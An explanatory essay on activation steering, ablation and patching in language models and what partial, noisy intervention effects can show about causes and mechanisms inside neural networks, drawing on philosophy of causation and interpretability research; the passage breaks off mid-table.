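# What Partial and Noisy Intervention Effects Can Establish About Mechanisms Inside Neural Networks

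## Steering, causes and mechanisms: the basic ideas

Activation steering is a technique for changing a neural network's behaviour while it runs. Researchers leave the trained weights alone and alter the activations, the numbers the network computes internally for a given input. Usually they take a vector meant to represent a concept or trait, add it to a language model's activations at one layer, and compare the resulting text with what the model writes without it. Some researchers use steering simply to control a model, while others treat the outcome as evidence about its mechanisms. If adding a vector for a concept brings out a behaviour, the model may contain a mechanism in which that concept plays a part.

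The evidence tends to be patchy. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors built from different activations in three families of language model, with targets such as taking on a persona or producing nonsense. At the best layer and strength for each kind of vector, the intended effect appeared in about 20% to 48% of trials on average. The strength needed also depends on the layer. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for pushing a model into another language, a gentle push was enough at the early layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, while layers around the twentieth needed one five times as strong. A strong push at the early layers made the text incoherent. Some inputs hardly respond at all. When *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) steered a model from English towards Chinese, some activations, mostly partway through a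 word, gave English at every strength. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that steering can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Adding a vector to a network's activations often produces the target behaviour on only a minority of trials, and only at some layers and strengths. Experiments in which language models sometimes report a concept that researchers have injected into their activations show this pattern. Whether such a result is evidence of a mechanism depends on what the researcher did to the network and on what "cause" and "mechanism" mean.

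### How researchers intervene on a network

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes this arrangement as a set of parallel streams, one at each token position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. The running vector is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite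 it, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 is available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

To build a steering vector, researchers collect two sets of examples that differ in the property of interest, such as polite and rude replies. They run the model on both, record the activations at a chosen layer, average within each set and subtract. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which μ⁺ is the mean activation over the positive examples and μ⁻ the mean over the negative ones:

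v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common on average and keeps every average difference between them, including unintended ones. If the polite replies also happen to be longer, v will carry some information about length. The average is also a poor summary when the differences for individual examples point in inconsistent directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traced unreliable steering mainly to this inconsistency and found that variation in the size of the differences mattered much less.

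Adding the vector is a single step of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, h′ is what the later layers receive, and α is the steering strength. If the stream held only three numbers, with h = (3, 0, 2), v = (0, 4, 1) and α = 2, the later layers would receive (3, 8, 4). A negative α shifts the stream in the opposite direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises how two steering methods differ. Activation Addition computes v from a single pair of contrasting prompts and adds it at one token position, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position as the model generates text.

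*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of a careful set-up. The experimenters added the vector v at layer 40, so it could affect the remaining half of the network, and scaled it to unit length so that α measured how far they moved the activations. They divided 100 items equally between training and testing. The model always output its most probable next token, so random sampling could not have caused any change in the output. The experimenters also ran the model at α = 0 as a control, because the steering software might not have reproduced the original responses exactly even without a vector.

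In ablation, a researcher removes the contribution of a component, such as a neuron or an attention head, or replaces it with an average value. If performance on some task drops, the component was contributing to that task. Neuroscientists have long used lesions for the same purpose. Millière and Buckner note that a single neuron often helps encode several unrelated concepts, so removing it disturbs more than the function under study, and the damage is hard to interpret.

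Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", where the expected answer is "Berlin". The researcher then runs the Germany prompt again, replacing one component's activation with the saved value from the France run. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component holds country information that the model uses to produce its answer. Repeating the swap over many components maps where the relevant information travels.

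All these techniques fit one formula. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the parts of a network as mediators, variables through which a cause has its effect. They measure a mediator's importance by running the model on an input x, changing the mediator z from its natural value z₁ to some other value z₂, and comparing an output measure m before and after:

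indirect effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The "do" marks a value that the researcher set rather than one the network computed. Ablation sets z₂ to zero or an average, and patching copies it from another run. Steering sets z₂ to h + αv, a value the network may never have produced on any input.

### What it takes to be a cause

A barometer falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure produces both, so turning the barometer's dial won't bring on a storm. Interventionist accounts of causation treat causes as the things one could use to change their effects, which rules out the barometer. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, the philosopher James Woodward says that X causes Y when some possible intervention changes the value of X and Y changes with it in a regular way. The change is regular if, in some range of background circumstances, setting X to a given value always leads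 to the same value of Y, or to the same stable probability distribution over its values.

X counts as a cause of Y if even one kind of intervention on X changes Y in some range of circumstances. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, give the example of a gas pedal: pressing it causes the car to accelerate, even though pressing it would do nothing in a car whose pedal had come loose from the motor. A change in the probability of Y also counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* suggests measuring such an effect as the difference between the expected values of Y when X is set to one value and then to another in the same circumstances. For a behaviour that either occurs or does not, the expected value is the probability that it occurs. The effect of a steering vector is then the success rate with the vector minus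 the false-positive rate, which is the share of trials without the vector on which the behaviour appears anyway. If the behaviour appears on 2% of trials without the vector and 20% with it, the effect is 18 percentage points.

Woodward's demand for regularity excludes ambiguous manipulations, whose effect depends on how one carries them out. For example, raising total cholesterol has no settled effect on the heart, because it can mean raising the low-density kind, a major risk factor for heart disease, or the high-density kind, which is largely harmless. Steering a model towards a broad concept such as "danger" could be ambiguous in the same way if different methods of building the steering vector led to different behaviour.

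Nor does every change to X count as an intervention on it. In the version that Woodward developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a manipulation that tests whether X causes Y must meet four conditions:

- It alone fixes the value of X, and the usual causes of X lose their influence.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. Giving patients a pill breaks this condition if the act of treatment makes them feel better and the drug does nothing.
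- Nothing that brings the manipulation about also affects Y by another route. An experimenter who looks at the air pressure before setting the barometer breaks this one, and so does a researcher who steers only on prompts that already invite the behaviour.
- It leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those that lie on the path from the manipulation through X to Y.

White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, compare the ideal intervention to a switch that, once on, makes X depend only on the switch. The conditions for an ideal intervention are themselves stated in causal terms, which may seem circular. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, accepts that they cannot reduce causation to something simpler, but denies that they make testing impossible. An experimenter need not know beforehand whether X causes Y, but must know how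 the manipulation works and what the other causes of Y are, so every test of one causal claim relies on other causal claims.

Causal relations also differ in their invariance, stability and specificity. Invariance is the degree to which the relation between X and Y holds as interventions set X to different values. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, allows that an invariant generalisation may have exceptions. Stability is the degree to which the relation holds as background conditions change, such as the wording of a language model's prompt. Blanchard and colleagues discuss an imaginary gene for risk-taking, whose effect on bungee-jumping is unstable because it depends on having a bungee site nearby and the money to use it. Specificity is the degree to which different values of the cause produce correspondingly different effects. Typewriter keys have specific effects because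 each prints its own letter, whereas fire alarm buttons that all ring the same bell do not.

### What a mechanism is

Doctors knew for decades that aspirin relieved pain before anyone worked out how, so they knew a cause without knowing its mechanism. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a looser definition that philosophers have since broadly adopted: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, through their organisation, are responsible for it. In the greenhouse effect, the parts include the sun, the Earth's surface and the gases of the atmosphere. They radiate and absorb energy, and their arrangement lets heat in more easily than out.

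The looser definition omits the word "regular" so that it covers mechanisms that work irregularly or only once. A behaviour that appears on one trial in five can therefore have a mechanism. The definition still requires organisation, meaning that the parts must do together what they could not do separately. A direction in a network's activations does not meet that requirement by itself, even if it steers reliably. The definition also ties each mechanism to a phenomenon and counts as its parts only those relevant to that phenomenon. Researchers who look for the mechanism behind a partial effect therefore have to say what they want to explain, because explaining why "the model sometimes does this" may involve different parts from explaining why "the model does this on prompts of one kind and not on others". Woodward's definition, which the encyclopedia quotes, is stricter. It requires that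 an invariant generalisation describe how each part behaves, and that one could change each of these generalisations independently of the rest.

Researchers who study neural networks use "mechanism" in several senses. Mueller and colleagues take a mechanism to be a causal chain from a cause to an effect. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find that "mechanistic interpretability" can mean anything from the search for causal mechanisms among a network's internal representations to any inspection of its activations or weights. Some researchers require a complete causal pathway from input to output. By that standard, even the well-known induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, are only part of the pathway. The philosophers' definition works well enough for networks. A mechanism is a set of parts of the network whose organised interaction produces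 a behaviour, and a circuit is a proposed mechanism stated as a set of components and the connections between them.

### Three claims that one result can suggest

A successful steering experiment invites three conclusions, and each needs its own evidence.

The *difference claim* is that adding this vector, at this layer and strength, changes how often the behaviour occurs on these prompts. In Woodward's terms, X is the residual stream at that layer, which the researcher changes directly.

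The *ordinary-cause claim* is that the variable the vector is named after, such as politeness or danger, is a cause of the behaviour when nobody is interfering with the network. The claim covers the range of values that the variable takes on ordinary inputs.

The *carrier claim* is that an identified set of parts, such as certain attention heads, transmits the effect to the output from the point where the vector is inserted.

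An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. A shop's engineers want to know why its customer-service chatbot sometimes offers to fetch a human agent, and they suspect that it responds to urgency. They average its activations over urgent messages, subtract the average over calm ones, and add the resulting "urgency" vector at layer 18 while the chatbot answers routine questions about delivery times. The chatbot offers a human agent in 3 out of 100 conversations without the vector and in 27 out of 100 with the vector at a strength of 6. A strength of 2 has no effect, and at 12 the replies turn to gibberish. The engineers get the same figures when they repeat the experiment on fresh messages. The difference claim is true, with an effect of 24 percentage points at a strength of 6.

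Yet urgency has no influence on these offers in ordinary operation. When the engineers rewrite calm messages as urgent ones and leave the requests unchanged, the rate stays at 3 in 100. Refund requests are what normally prompt the offers. In the engineers' sample, urgent messages asked for refunds far more often than calm ones, so the subtraction picked up refund requests along with urgency. If the engineers remove the refund part of the vector, the vector no longer affects the offers. The ordinary-cause claim is therefore false of urgency, though a similar claim about refund requests would be true.

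The engineers also notice that five attention heads in layer 22 become much more active whenever they add the vector, and they propose that these heads are the circuit that produces the offers. But when they ablate all five, the steered chatbot still offers a human agent in 27 of 100 conversations, and no other part of the network has compensated for their loss. The heads respond to the urgency in the vector and make the replies more apologetic. Their activity and the offers rise together because the vector causes both. The offers depend on the feed-forward parts of layers 19 to 21, which detect the refund request and which the engineers never examined.

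## Whether adding a vector is a clean intervention

The four conditions on an intervention apply to a particular variable, so steering can meet them for one variable and break them for another. Suppose X is the whole residual stream at one layer and one token position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the ideal manipulation as a "surgical" change, after which Y changes only because X did. Steering comes close to that. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that a transformer adds every update at a token position to that position's stream. The vector can therefore influence later layers only through the stream.

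Steering breaks one condition for a clean intervention, which is that the usual causes of the variable being changed should lose their influence on it. The steered activation h′ = h + αv still depends on the prompt through h. This does little harm if the researcher runs the same prompt with and without the vector, because h is then the same in both runs until the model begins to write different text.

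Adding a vector that a researcher has named after a concept, such as politeness or danger, may change other things along with that concept. It may also put the network into an off-distribution state, one that no ordinary input produces, or cause the observed behaviour through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary operation.

### Vectors that change several variables at once

Philosophers call a manipulation fat-handed if it changes other causes of the outcome along with the variable of interest, as a thick finger presses two keys at once. Sometimes no available manipulation can avoid this. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses the idea to explain how a mechanism relates to its parts without supposing that either causes changes in the other. Adding a politeness vector that also lengthens replies is fat-handed in the ordinary sense, so if users rate the steered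 replies more highly, it may be because they like long answers.

The problem with an ambiguous manipulation, such as setting total cholesterol, is instead that the variable combines parts that have different effects. Spirtes and Scheines work out the cholesterol example with invented figures in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Each of the two kinds of cholesterol can be low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when one is high and the other is low.

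| High-density kind | Low-density kind | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

The risk across the whole population, given how common each combination is, comes to about 48%. A doctor who sets a patient's total to medium may therefore lower the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%. If a drug reaches the medium level by way of the low-density kind in a share p of patients and the high-density kind in the rest, a trial will find a risk of

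0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

A drug with p = 0.9 gives 73%, and one with p = 0.2 gives 24%. Randomising the patients does not help, and Spirtes and Scheines stress that nothing in such a trial would show that the result depended on how the drug changed the total. They think reporting the whole range from 10% to 80%, or answering "can't tell", is more honest than reporting the one figure the trial happened to produce.

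An ambiguous manipulation can still have what Spirtes and Scheines call a determinate effect. In a variant of the example, the risk depends only on the total, so it is 30% however the medium level is reached. The same manipulation has no determinate effect on another disease in the example, which only the high-density kind causes. Whether a variable is too coarse therefore depends on the outcome being studied.

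A "danger" vector might combine the idea that the user is in danger, which makes a model more likely to help, with the idea that the request is dangerous, which makes it refuse. The effect on refusals then depends on the proportions of the two ideas, which depend on the examples used to build the vector. Researchers would have to rebuild the vector from different examples to expose this problem, because repeating the experiment with the same vector would keep the proportions the same.

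### Dependence on the contrast words

Experiments that inject a concept often use a vector for a single word. The researchers record the activation just before the model answers a request such as "Tell me about oceans", and subtract the average activation for a set of other words, the contrast set. In symbols, for a word w and a contrast set S:

v = h(w) − mean of h(s) over the words s in S

An "ocean vector" can be made by subtracting the average activation for a set of contrast words from the activation for "ocean", so the vector depends on which contrast words are used. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for how closely a word relates to the sea and one for how concrete it is, and "ocean" gives (6, 4). If the contrast words are abstract nouns with an average of (1, 0), the vector is (5, 4), which pushes the model towards concrete things as well as the sea. If they are household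 objects with an average of (1, 4), the vector is (5, 0), which pushes the model only towards the sea.

In 2026 researchers were asking whether models that report injected concepts would still do so if the vectors came from a different contrast set. If the reports disappeared, they would be partly an artefact of the original set. If they persisted with only some sets, those sets might share something that helps produce the reports.

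Under the formula, replacing the contrast set S with another set T changes every word's vector by the same amount, the average over S minus the average over T. The choice of contrast set might therefore affect whether a model reports anything unusual at all, but it could hardly explain by itself why the model names the ocean in one trial and bread in another. It could still make the word-specific part of the vector more or less effective, because later layers respond nonlinearly. Using larger sets reduces the effect of which words happen to be sampled, but not the effect of which kind of word is used. Two large random samples of the same kind of word will have similar averages, but a thousand verbs and a thousand nouns may not.

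### States that ordinary inputs do not produce

Even a vector that contained only the intended concept could push the network's activations to values that never occur naturally. Patching can do this too, even though it uses only values the network has computed. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

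Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that something similar will happen for almost any shape if one patches enough pairs. They also measured the divergence for three common methods. One adds a difference of averages, as steering does. Another replaces activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation from a dictionary of learned features. The third, distributed alignment search, uses optimisation to find a direction along which patching has the desired effect. They calculated how far the altered activations would have to move to match the natural ones, and for all three methods this distance exceeded the baseline for natural activations.

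A high success rate does not guarantee a small divergence. In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues trained one search to produce the right behaviour and another to stay close to natural activations. Both succeeded on more than 99% of trials, but the first had a divergence of 0.032 and the second 0.007.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it does not affect the later layers. If a weight matrix W turns the extra part u into zero, then W(h + u) = Wh, and the rest of the network receives the same input as it would without u. Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" only if it activates a hidden pathway (a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind) or changes behaviour in contexts the researchers did not test.

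Their example is small enough to check by hand. A network receives four numbers and passes them to three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. A positive total means class A. The third unit computes a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄, which is never positive on the natural inputs:

- The class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and they activate the first unit and the second unit respectively.
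- The class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and they activate nothing.

The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The last number is negative, which never happens naturally, and the third unit activates with an output of 0.5. The network therefore answers A by a route that it does not use for any natural A input. Adding the same vector to the other class B input also produces the answer A, but through the first unit, which the network also uses for one of the natural A inputs. The same vector can therefore succeed on one input through a unit that the network normally uses to answer A, and on another through a unit that no natural A input uses. The success rate does not distinguish these cases.

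Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation back among the natural class A activations and checking whether the effect persists. In the example, the nearest such point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are inactive, so the answer A disappears. This happens for both inputs, including the one on which only the ordinary unit was active. Failing this check is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it does not establish that a hidden unit caused the effect.

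### The dormant-pathway illusion

Makelov and colleagues had already described a more surprising way to reach a hidden pathway. It arises when researchers patch only one direction in the activations. If v is a vector of length 1, and p_A and p_B measure how far the activations on prompts A and B extend along it, the patched activation is

h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

This is the steering formula with the strength set by the difference between two prompts.

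An activation might consist of two numbers. The first varies from prompt to prompt but is causally disconnected, meaning it does not affect anything later in the network. The second is dormant. It is 0 on every natural prompt, but if it changed, the network would add twice its value to the output. Prompt A gives (5, 0) and prompt B gives (1, 0).

Patching the first number turns (1, 0) into (5, 0), which has no effect because the network ignores that number. Patching the second replaces 0 with 0. Replacing the whole activation also gives (5, 0), so the output still doesn't change. But patching along the diagonal, v = (1/√2, 1/√2), does change it. The two prompts differ by 4/√2 in this direction, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2) and the activation becomes (3, 2). Changing the second number from 0 to 2 raises the output by 4. The patch works because the diagonal combines the disconnected number,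 which differs between the prompts, with the dormant number, which affects the output. A researcher who saw only the result might conclude that the diagonal carries the information that distinguishes A from B.

Plain steering is less prone to this problem. A difference of averages contains only what varies in the data, so the difference between the two activations is (4, 0), with no component in the dormant direction. The risk is greater when an optimiser searches for whichever direction changes the output.

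Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John have gone to a shop and must complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that seemed to encode which name came first, and measured how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. In the feed-forward part of layer 8, the patch removed 46.7% of that preference. Without the disconnected part of the direction, it removed only 13.5%, and swapping the layer's entire feed-forward activation made the preference slightly stronger. A direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Patching it removed 140.7% of the preference, enough to reverse it on average, and still removed 127.5% without the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore.

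In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the test that removes the disconnected part. They apply it to a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first two numbers work as in the example above, and the third carries the input to the output. Patching the third number from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives 5, as it should. But the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a part that the output ignores. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, the patch gave only 1.8, so the test would reject the genuine direction.

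Wu and colleagues' calculation leaves the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), shorter than the unit length that the patching formula requires. At unit length, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes the test. The illusory direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves exactly the same direction. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can give the wrong result, but the error here is that the illusory direction passes. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the three numbers would make the illusory direction look like the genuine one.

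The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger because it includes the results of swapping the whole feed-forward activation. Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the layer instead contains two real signals that normally cancel, and that the patch disturbs only one. They found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect does not depend on anything the layer learned.

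Wu and colleagues also argue that nobody should have been misled, because the patch had failed. It changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of trials, compared with success rates of around 85% that they report in other work. They add that a drop of about 50% in preference could mean a shift in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Such a small shift is possible on this measure, but GPT-2 usually favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference would lower the odds to roughly 6 to 1. The patch had a substantial effect, though it seldom changed the answer. Researchers who accept partial effects as evidence are therefore most at risk from this illusion.

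Wu and colleagues have the better case on a further experiment, which changed a model's answers about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may have represented only "give this answer". This objection does not apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentences for testing.

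The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and obtained success rates of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. They accept that the geometry behind the effect is common but reject the term "illusion". Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

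### How often interventions use hidden pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which interventions succeeded by the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, worked around this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway had a threshold just above the highest value any test prompt reached, so it never came on without an intervention. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". If switching the pathways off reversed the answer, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

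Distance from natural activations was a poor sign that an intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The wrong-mechanism successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small change was enough to activate a planted pathway.

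Liu and Chen got better results from a test further along the network. They held each later neuron within the range it showed on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when a pathway drove individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

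Optimisation made the problem worse, as expected from the two-number example. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, they reduced the share to below 5% by penalising unnatural activity in the later layers, but this also lowered the success rate somewhat.

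The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of the successes of standard methods relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, and at most 0.2% did for adding a difference of averages, the method closest to steering. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that Liu and Chen had barred from the most obvious directions, where about 30% of successes on the "is" and "are" task relied heavily on such neurons. In models with planted pathways, however, the check caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons went out of range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unnatural. It also examined only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it could have missed a pathway that ran through attention.

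### What an unclean manipulation can still show

None of these faults undermines the difference claim. If adding a vector makes a behaviour more common, it does so whether the vector is pure or mixed, and whether it acts through a pathway the model ordinarily uses or one that is normally dormant. Liu and Chen similarly allow that unnatural computation may be acceptable if the claim is only that a set of directions is sufficient to control the behaviour. That claim may be enough for someone who wants to control a model.

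A hidden pathway is also a real part of the network, and Wu and colleagues say that well-supported examples would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure. Such examples would show what the weights can do from some internal state, but not what they do on ordinary inputs.

A fat-handed manipulation supports a weaker claim, that at least one of the things it changed makes a difference, alone or in combination. The shop's engineers could have concluded from their "urgency" vector that something in the mixture prompted offers of a human agent. To narrow this down, researchers can build a separate vector from each of several sets of examples or contrast words that share the concept but differ in as much else as possible. If the effect stays the same across these vectors, it is probably determinate in Spirtes and Scheines's sense, and the mixture matters little for that outcome. If the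 effect varies, researchers should report the range. They can test other explanations with random vectors and scrambled labels.

Evidence for the ordinary-cause claim has to come from states the network reaches without steering. Researchers can change the concept in the prompt and leave the rest of the request alone, as the shop's engineers did with their calm messages, and check whether the behaviour shifts in the same direction as under steering.

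## What an effect on only some trials shows

A steering vector that produces a behaviour on 20% of trials can still be a cause of that behaviour, because Woodward's definition counts a change in a stable probability as an effect. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "if an intervention set X to x, Y would be y" is true only if y would follow every such intervention in the circumstances under study. So if the model mentions the sea on one trial in five with the vector added, "adding the vector makes the model mention the sea" is false, though "adding the vector gives the model a 20% chance of mentioning the sea" may be true.

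The second statement still requires the 20% rate to be stable. If the rate changes whenever researchers pick new prompts of the same kind, they have measured a feature of the particular prompts they chose.

### A mechanism that often fails

Neurons signal to one another through a mechanism that neuroscientists understand well but that often fails. An electrical impulse reaches a neuron's terminal and opens channels that let in calcium. The calcium causes sacs of neurotransmitter to fuse with the cell membrane and release their contents, which cross a gap and bind to receptors on the next cell. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, put the chance that an impulse releases any transmitter at 0.2 to 0.8 for connections in the brain, with measurements in living animals towards the low end. If ten impulses reach a cell at about the same time, between two and eight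 typically release transmitter, but the number on any one occasion can range from zero to ten.

Transmitter release has a mechanism even though it sometimes fails. Neuroscientists know its parts, and they can change the failure rate by acting on one of them. *Adenosine A1 receptor activation mediates the developmental shift* describes an experiment on a receptor for adenosine, a chemical that occurs naturally in the brain. In mature connections between certain cells of the cortex, transmission failed 24% of the time under ordinary conditions, 5% when the experimenters blocked the receptor and 44% when they activated it strongly. In immature connections it failed only 7% of the time, and blocking the receptor made no difference. So mature connections are less reliable because the brain's own adenosine is acting on this receptor.

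The failure rate also depends on how many release sites a connection has. If it has n sites and each independently works with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Five sites that each work a quarter of the time would all fail on about 24% of impulses.

We accept this mechanism because we know its parts and how changing them affects the failure rate. A 20% success rate in a steering experiment is compatible with a similar mechanism, but it doesn't show what the parts are or how changing them would affect the failure rate.

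### Must a mechanism be regular?

Machamer and colleagues required a mechanism to behave the same way "always or for the most part" under the same conditions, and used neurotransmission as an example. Bogen (2005), in *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations*, objected that producing an effect is different from producing it regularly. According to Krickel, in *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation*, Bogen's argument drew on the fact that transmitter release fails more often than it succeeds. Because some causes may simply operate irregularly, Bogen called it "an article of faith" that a full enough description of the conditions would restore regularity by predicting every failure.

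Andersen's *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation* (2011) keeps the requirement that mechanisms be regular, but allows for several kinds and degrees of regularity. Scientists use mechanisms to explain what generally happens, and in her view only something regular can support such generalisations. As Krickel reads her, a mechanism that mostly fails is still regular if researchers can identify what interfered each time, or if it succeeds at a consistent rate. *Against Regular and Irregular Characterizations of Mechanisms* (2022) argues for a stochastic characterisation of mechanisms, on the grounds that requiring full regularity would exclude too many processes and requiring none would make mechanisms useless for prediction.

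Krickel rejects both of Andersen's conditions. Scientists accept the standard account of transmitter release without knowing what goes wrong on each failure, and the release probability of a single terminal can change over time. A process that never succeeds would also count as regular, and any minimum above zero would be arbitrary. Krickel proposes instead that a type of mechanism explains a type of phenomenon if it brings about that phenomenon more often than it brings about any other, or if no other mechanism brings about the phenomenon as often. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, a disorder that the infection can cause, but everyone with paresis has had syphilis, so syphilis explains paresis.

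Krickel's comparison between rival mechanisms is awkward to apply to steering. Suppose a vector raises the rate of a behaviour from 1% to 20%, and researchers run equal numbers of trials with and without it. About 95% of the occurrences will come from steered trials, but that share depends on how many steered trials the researchers chose to run. In ordinary use nobody adds the vector, so it accounts for none of the occurrences. To support a claim about what ordinarily causes the behaviour, the comparison would have to count what produces it in ordinary use.

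All these philosophers accept that transmitter release has a mechanism, so all their views allow a process with a low success rate to have one. They disagree about how to treat failures that have no discoverable explanation, but that problem hardly arises in a neural network.

### Where the variation comes from

Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same activations and output in a network. A language model's text can still vary because the software draws each token at random from the output probabilities, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same prompt, vector and seed, the model writes the same text again, except in rare cases where hardware rounding errors change the choice between nearly tied tokens. Researchers can therefore replay any failed trial to look for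 the reason, which neuroscientists can't do with a synapse.

A success rate combines this sampling noise with differences between prompts or concepts. If a vector works on 20% of trials across 100 prompts, it might always work on 20 prompts and never on the other 80, or it might have a 20% chance on every one. Running each prompt ten times with different seeds distinguishes these cases. If the prompt fully determines the outcome, each prompt gives either ten successes or none. If every prompt has a 20% chance, about three quarters of them will give between one and three successes, and about 11% will give none. Real results may well fall between these two cases.

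Synapses show the same kind of mixture. *Independent Regulation of Basal Neurotransmitter Release Efficacy* (Ermolyuk, Alder and colleagues, 2012) notes that release probability varies widely even among synapses on the same nerve fibre. This probability depends largely on how many sacs of transmitter are ready for release and how likely each one is to fuse with the membrane. Averaging over many synapses would have hidden both factors.

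Researchers who find that the prompt decides the outcome should look for what distinguishes the prompts that work. If the effect is equally likely on every prompt, they should ask what keeps it weak. The amount of evidence they have also depends on which case holds. Suppose they run 20 prompts 50 times each and measure a rate of 20%. If the effect is equally likely on every prompt, they have 1,000 independent trials, and the typical error in the measured rate is about 1.3 percentage points. If the prompt decides the outcome, they have only 20 independent observations, and the typical error is about 9 points.

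### How a constant push gives a low success rate

An intervention can do the same thing inside the network on every trial and still change the answer only occasionally. Suppose a model must say "yes" or "no" when asked whether it notices anything unusual, and without the vector the probability of "yes" is 0.001. The log-odds of "yes" are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "no":

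log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ −6.9

If the vector always adds 4, the log-odds rise to −2.9, a probability of about 0.05. The model still outputs "no" on about 95 trials out of 100, although the vector multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 55 on every trial.

How much the same push changes the success rate depends on where the model starts:

| Probability of "yes" without the vector | With 4 added to the log-odds | Difference in percentage points |
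|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 5.2% | 5.1 |
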